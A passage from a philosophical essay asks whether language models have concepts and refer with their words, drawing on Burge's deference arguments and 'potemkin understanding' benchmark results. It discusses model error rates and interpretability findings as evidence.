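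The second premise is that a model has nothing of the kind. The intention can be implicit, so speakers needn't consciously think about what they mean. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and her implicit intention consists in one of them, rather than the other, leading her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't have even this, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind the text is about.

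A language model represents a word the same way in every context only at the first step of its computation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that in an older type of system, each word has one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river. Modern language models also start from a fixed vector for each token, but a mechanism called self-attention then repeatedly adjusts what the model computes for that token based on the surrounding text. This is how a model can work out what "it" refers to in different sentences. After a few layers, the internal activity for "bat" should differ between a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket.

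If one of these two patterns causes a model to write "bat", the model meets much of the standard that Hattiangadi and Schoubye set for Sita. Researchers could test this by having a model complete "A bat is stuck in the window, so" and swapping one pattern for the other. If the continuation changed from opening the window at dusk to fetching a ladder and returning the bat to its owner, the pattern would be playing the same role as Sita's concept. The experiment in which Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit" suggests that internal states can control word choice like this. Some evidence points the other way, because the neuron in Llama that helped to write "John" did so for both the Gospel author and the password cracker. But a single neuron is a very small part of a model's computation, and other parts could easily distinguish the two Johns.

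Models also seem to handle the aardvark case. If a user mentions that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon should eat, a competent model will recommend insects. If another user asks when Napoleon died, it will say 1821. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a person who names an aardvark Napoleon acquires a second concept, which explains the new use of the name. The model behaves as if it distinguishes two such concepts, although behaviour alone can't show what causes its answers.

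Their other arguments for the second premise are weaker. They point out that tokens often don't match units of meaning, and GPT-4 does split "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". But letters don't match units of meaning either, and readers still recover the words. They also say that the same type of network could train on proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and that it has no way of knowing which it is processing. This describes the network before training, and we can infer little from it about what the network has learned afterwards.

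Names that many people share are a harder test. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the dominant source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, in which case a bank's chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a rule based only on training, but it has less force if we also count the customer's records, which are in the chatbot's context window and came from the customer.

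### Same weights, different community

Even if a model has separate states for the two kinds of bat, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that neither state is about bats. The states may only track which words tend to occur together, such as "bat" with "cave" or "bat" with "wicket". Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but quite different meanings. A model trained on English* texts would presumably learn the same weights and write the same sentences as a model trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that nothing in a model is sensitive to what its words mean.

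But this is Burge's thought experiment with a model in place of the patient. If the patient's community had used "arthritis" differently, he would have been the same inside and said the same things. Burge inferred that the word's meaning came partly from the community, not that the word was meaningless. Someone who accepts that argument can say the model's words mean one thing among speakers of English and another among speakers of English*.

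Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the patient has intentions and the model doesn't. Whether this answer works depends on what an intention to defer involves. Many children would lack one if it required thoughts about the speech community. If it requires only a state that selects one of our words and keeps to its established use, capable models probably have it. The state doesn't have to contain the information that connects the word to bats, because deference supplies that connection. This is a reasonable argument that a model's words refer, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

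### A content, but whose belief?

Suppose a model's word "arthritis" does mean arthritis. When the model writes that arthritis affects only joints, the sentence is true and is about a real disease, but it doesn't follow that the model believes it. In a short story about Burge's patient, the model might write that his arthritis had spread to his thigh, and these words would have their ordinary meaning too. Luke could likewise type the sentence about Peano as an example of a common mistake. Deference gives all these sentences their content in the same way, so we can't use it to work out which of them anyone accepts.

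To find out whether a model believes that arthritis is a disease of the joints, we would have to see what it does with that definition. If it tells someone with an aching thigh to look for another cause, and does so again when the patient suggests arthritis himself, it is using the definition and standing by it. A model that recited the definition but diagnosed arthritis in the thigh would still have borrowed the word from our language with the same reference, but we would have much less reason to say that it believed the definition.

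Deference doesn't supply understanding either. Burge's patient knows how arthritis feels, which of his joints it affects and what stiffness may mean. He relies on doctors mainly for the limits of what counts as arthritis. O'Madagain suggests that people can know that quarks have the same spin as antiquarks without being able to identify what they are talking about. Many of them could do nothing with this knowledge except repeat it or ask a physicist. A language model can usually define both "arthritis" and "quark" better than these people can, so it has less need to rely on experts for definitions. But it may lack the patient's ability to connect the word "arthritis" with a particular sore wrist.

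## Concepts a model can define but not apply

A model may define a term well and still be unable to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to fill in the last word of the third line of an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out". GPT-4o chose "soft", although a word such as "about" would have rhymed. When they asked whether "soft" rhymes with "out", it correctly said no.

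"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls failures like this "potemkins", after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Whether GPT-4o has the concept of an ABAB rhyme scheme depends on what having a concept requires besides being able to define it.

### What else a concept might require

The ability to sort instances from non-instances isn't strictly necessary for having a concept, because Putnam had the concept of an elm even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech.

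Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that the soup is cold and that the bridge is orange must also be able to think that the bridge is cold and that the soup is orange. In general, anyone who can think that *a* is F must be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a concept of. Evans makes an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a bridge being divisible by three. He treats this ability as part of what it is to have concepts, whereas Fodor treats a similar pattern as evidence for an inner language.

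Language models easily write new combinations of words, but writing a sentence about orange soup isn't enough to show that a model can think about it. Drawing sensible conclusions from the new combination, such as that the soup may contain carrots, would be better evidence. The constraint also concerns only what someone can think, not whether they apply the concept correctly. GPT-4o could presumably discuss ABAB schemes in hymns, limericks or Welsh and still make the mistake of choosing "soft".

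On the conceptual role view, having a concept means making the right inferences with it. Someone with the concept of an uncle will infer from "George is Paul's brother" and "Paul has a son" that George is an uncle. Mancoridis and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a family in which George and Paul are brothers, Paul has a wife called Paulina, and George's mother Rebecca also has a daughter called Justine. They asked whether this family includes an uncle and his nephew. The description doesn't show that it does, because it doesn't mention any children of Paul or Justine. GPT-4o got this wrong, although it could explain that an uncle is the brother of a nephew's parent.

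Conceptual role theorists have difficulty saying which inferences matter. If they all do, Burge's patient and his doctor have different concepts of arthritis, because only the patient infers that an ache in the thigh could be arthritis. If only a few are essential, they probably include the one from "arthritis" to "in a joint", which the patient doesn't make. A theorist who wants to credit him with the concept should require a good share of the usual inferences, but no particular one.

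The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that human concepts connect general reasoning with many special kinds of information. Fisher's *Distinctively Human* illustrates Shea's account with the concept of lavender. We can use this concept to infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple. It also gives us access to how lavender looks and smells, how it feels to pick it, and what it reminds us of. Someone wondering whether to plant it by the front door can imagine bees humming there without first putting this into words. Shea compares concepts to plug-and-play devices because we can plug them into our senses, our emotions and our control of movement.

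Fisher argues that language models fail this test because they can't see, smell or pick lavender. She adds that they seem to have no long-term memory for facts about it and only produce likely words. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that models store facts, including some they can't always recall. Her first argument is stronger, but many models now accept images, and even a model trained only on text can learn some of the structure of experience. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a finding that such models represent colour words in a way that matches the geometry of human colour perception.

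In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that a model with a map of the colours may have a special-purpose system in which it could run simulations. He doesn't insist that having concepts requires plug-and-play connections. He thinks "concept" is a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A definition that required only free combination would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. A more demanding one would also require things like working memory and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. On either definition, he sees a deep difference between people and current chatbots.

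This difference matters for planning a garden, but it doesn't explain the mistakes with the poem or the family. Working out whether George has a nephew, for example, doesn't require a sense of smell.

### Defining, sorting, writing and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

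- classifying: saying whether an example was an instance of the concept;
- generating: writing an instance that met extra conditions, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity";
- editing: changing an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of these answers that were wrong. For classifying, the researchers doubled it, so that a model that guessed would score 1. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers without the doubling.

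| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to write an example from game theory, but it misclassified only 18 per cent of such examples. Claude made no mistakes in writing examples of psychological biases, but it misclassified 31 per cent of such examples.

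Some of these failures may have little to do with the concepts, for reasons that don't apply to the answer about George. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so Gemini's failure on every game theory concept covers at most nine answers. The extra conditions could also trip a model up. For some games, no two numbers in the payoff table could be the same, so a model could understand zero-sum games and still fail by repeating a number. For the biases, the models classified Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and three experts decided the right answer by majority vote. A model could disagree with the majority about a stranger's state of mind without being confused about the concept.

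### Why a short exam works for people

A teacher can't check a student's verdict on every possible poem, but a few questions are normally enough to show whether the student understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues offer an explanation. They represent a way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and they call the correct one *f\**. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that only someone with the correct understanding could get right. If *f* is a way a human might understand the concept, and it agrees with *f\** on the keystone, then it agrees with *f\** on every example.

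Suppose people only ever understand the haiku in two ways. Most know that its three lines follow a 5-7-5 syllable pattern, but some think the pattern is 5-8-5. Asking whether a particular 5-7-5 poem is a haiku is then a keystone, because anyone with the wrong pattern will say no. But a model might follow a stranger rule, on which a 5-7-5 poem is a haiku unless it mentions a river. It would answer the keystone question correctly if the poem was about frogs, but it would wrongly reject every 5-7-5 poem that mentions a river.

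So exams written for people are good tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. This argument is sound, and it's important because developers often report their models' scores on human exams. But it doesn't show that models actually have strange misunderstandings like the rule about rivers. As evidence of those, Mancoridis and colleagues rely on mistakes that they think no person who could define the concept would make.

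### Do people fail like this too?

A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never measured how often people fail the same tasks. Both points are fair. A student can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and be unable to find a Pareto-optimal outcome, so a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people.

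Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by making the keystone harder. They looked at cases where a model had defined a concept and also classified up to four examples correctly, and checked whether it then got ten more right. The proportion of cases in which it did was 0.19 with the definition alone and 0.40 with four correct examples, which they regard as a modest gain. But both results are compatible with models that are usually right, because such a model would still often get at least one of the ten wrong. A model with an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20), and one with a 91 per cent chance would do so about 39 per cent of the time.

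People's errors are also less orderly than the argument requires. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models everyday problems that differed by as little as one word. Both could tell when soup would get warmer but did badly on a version in which it was on the table getting colder. These problems tested causal reasoning, not definitions, but they show that people can also succeed on one question and fail on a very similar one.

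GPT-4o's choice of "soft" may have been a slip. The word sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the wrong lines. A person writing quickly could do the same and notice it on rereading. It is still hard to imagine someone explaining the ABAB scheme and then seriously defending "soft", but GPT-4o didn't defend it either.

### Slips and self-contradiction

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models have consistent but mistaken ideas of a concept or conflicting ones. They had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judge in a separate conversation whether each was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason before answering, did so 2 per cent of the time or less.

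This suggests that many of the contradictions were slips, which models avoid when they have time to think. But DeepSeek-R1 also got more than half of its edits wrong, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong. The researchers conclude that potemkins come from conflicting ideas of a concept. For DeepSeek-R1, a consistent misconception or trouble with the task seems a more likely cause.

In a further experiment, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and then marked their own answers. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 described two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong. Across all the models, the marks disagreed with the answers in 31 per cent of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on how often models misunderstand, because a model that understood the concept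 would have marked the answer correctly. That doesn't follow if some of the disagreements are slips in marking. Claude had to count back through the generations to reach its first answer, so it had probably grasped what third cousins are.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that, because of how models are built, they learn to explain a procedure and to carry it out along separate pathways that don't coordinate. If that is right, better models of the same general design should still have the problem.

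### Newer models

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts. They measured only whether a model's later judgment agreed with what it had written, and did not repeat the definition tasks. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one test, the model was asked to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then to solve it.

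| Model | Accepts its own examples | Rejects its own non-examples | Solves its own "none of the above" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2's score on the last test is within the margin of error of guessing. The higher scores don't show that newer models have improved, because GPT-4o also scored almost perfectly on several tests involving examples and properties. The concepts came from standard exam questions and may be easier to handle than slant rhyme.

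In medicine, the models that agreed with themselves most were also the ones that most often repeated mistakes doctors had identified. Within a single model, however, agreement didn't predict which concepts the model would get wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that some models may tend to answer yes, which would lead them to approve their good and bad answers alike.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) comes closer to the original question by comparing how often models describe a correct strategy with how often they carry one out, in a game where competing firms choose their locations. Across 135 judgments, GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies between 19 and 33 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers guided its reasoning, but it acted correctly only once. The stronger GPT-5-mini acted correctly between 7 and 26 per cent of the time. Under the most helpful guidance,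 it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, at 25.9 per cent. This closes the gap only in a weak sense, because equal scores can mean that a model does both things well or both badly, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out about a similar measure.

The strongest models do better. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra rarely have trouble applying a definition that is in their context. The test used 1,244 items in which the prompt gave a word a new meaning. This result counts against the idea that language models as such can't apply what they can explain. It doesn't prove that these models can apply every definition they produce from memory, but once a model has written out the definition of an ABAB scheme, that definition is in its context too.

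Strong models can also have the opposite problem of using a concept well but judging its definition badly. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice errors in altered definitions. In 69 cases, every model missed the error. The researchers had removed an essential part of one definition, and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted it while supplying the missing part in its own reasoning. It knew the term so well that it filled the gap without noticing it. If this is common, asking for definitions can underestimate a model's understanding as well as overestimate it.

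### Signs of understanding inside a model

These tests can't show whether a model's definition and its use of a word come from the same internal state. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding in a model's internal workings. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model was reading about it in English or another language or looking at a picture. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was mentioned or shown, so it wasn't just a pattern for bridges or famous landmarks. The pattern also influences what the model says. When the researchers fixed it at ten times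 its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and tracking those facts as they change. The Othello network, for example, had an internal record of the board that changed with each move and guided its choice of the next one.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. Beckmann and Queloz cite experiments by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and failed on the others. After much more training it suddenly began to get the others right, a change researchers call "grokking". It had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle and to add numbers by combining their turns. Grokking usually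 makes a network simpler inside.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that a single model can contain such mechanisms alongside memorised passages and crude shortcuts. This could explain how GPT-4o defined a rhyming scheme and then failed to use it. Many textbooks define the ABAB scheme in nearly the same words, so the model could have reproduced a memorised definition while a different mechanism produced the word "soft".

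Researchers could check this explanation with Evans's test for a common cause. They would find a pattern that is active when a model defines slant rhyme, then switch it off. If the model got worse at defining, recognising and writing slant rhymes, its definition and its uses of the concept would share a source. If only the definition got worse, the model had probably been reciting it. The method that found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern doesn't always identify a model's real concepts, so a negative result would prove little.

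### How much error deference can excuse

Burge's patient misapplies "arthritis" and still has the concept, so GPT-4o's mistakes with rhyme don't by themselves show that it lacks the concept of rhyme. Putnam is a more extreme case, because he would do no better than chance at sorting elms from beeches, which would give him a potemkin rate of 1.

But both men are missing information that experts have, whereas GPT-4o had the poem and the definition and could tell that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft", so an expert on poetry would have had nothing to add. Deference can make up for not knowing exactly what a concept covers, but not for failing to draw a conclusion from what one already knows. Failing to apply a concept is therefore more serious for "uncle" and "haiku", whose definitions settle nearly every case, than for "elm" or "catastrophizing", which take expertise to apply.

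Even when experts have the information a speaker lacks, the speaker can be too wrong to share their concept. Burge's example is someone who thinks "orangutan" is a fruit drink. We wouldn't say that this person believes they have been drinking orangutans for breakfast, because they have only the word and not the concept. The arthritis patient, by contrast, uses his concept correctly in ordinary cases and only mistakenly extends it.

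A model would have only the word for a concept if it could define it but sorted examples at random, couldn't write any of its own, and didn't improve when corrected. By this standard, most of the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested had more than the word. They classified nearly three-quarters of the examples correctly, where guessing would have got half, and 60 per cent of the examples they wrote were acceptable. Qwen2-VL came close to sorting at random on psychological biases, where it classified 41 per cent of the posts wrongly, but 73 per cent of the examples it wrote of those biases were acceptable.

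Deferring also requires noticing when one needs to. Burge's patient took his question to a doctor, but a model reading part of a contract may not realise it has a question to ask. Suppose the contract defines "business day" to include Saturday, but the definition is on a page the model hasn't seen. The model will probably use the ordinary meaning and give the wrong deadline. In the contract tests in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, a model that made this kind of mistake answered correctly once it saw the definition. It was in much the same position as the patient, who was wrong about one limit of a concept until someone told him.
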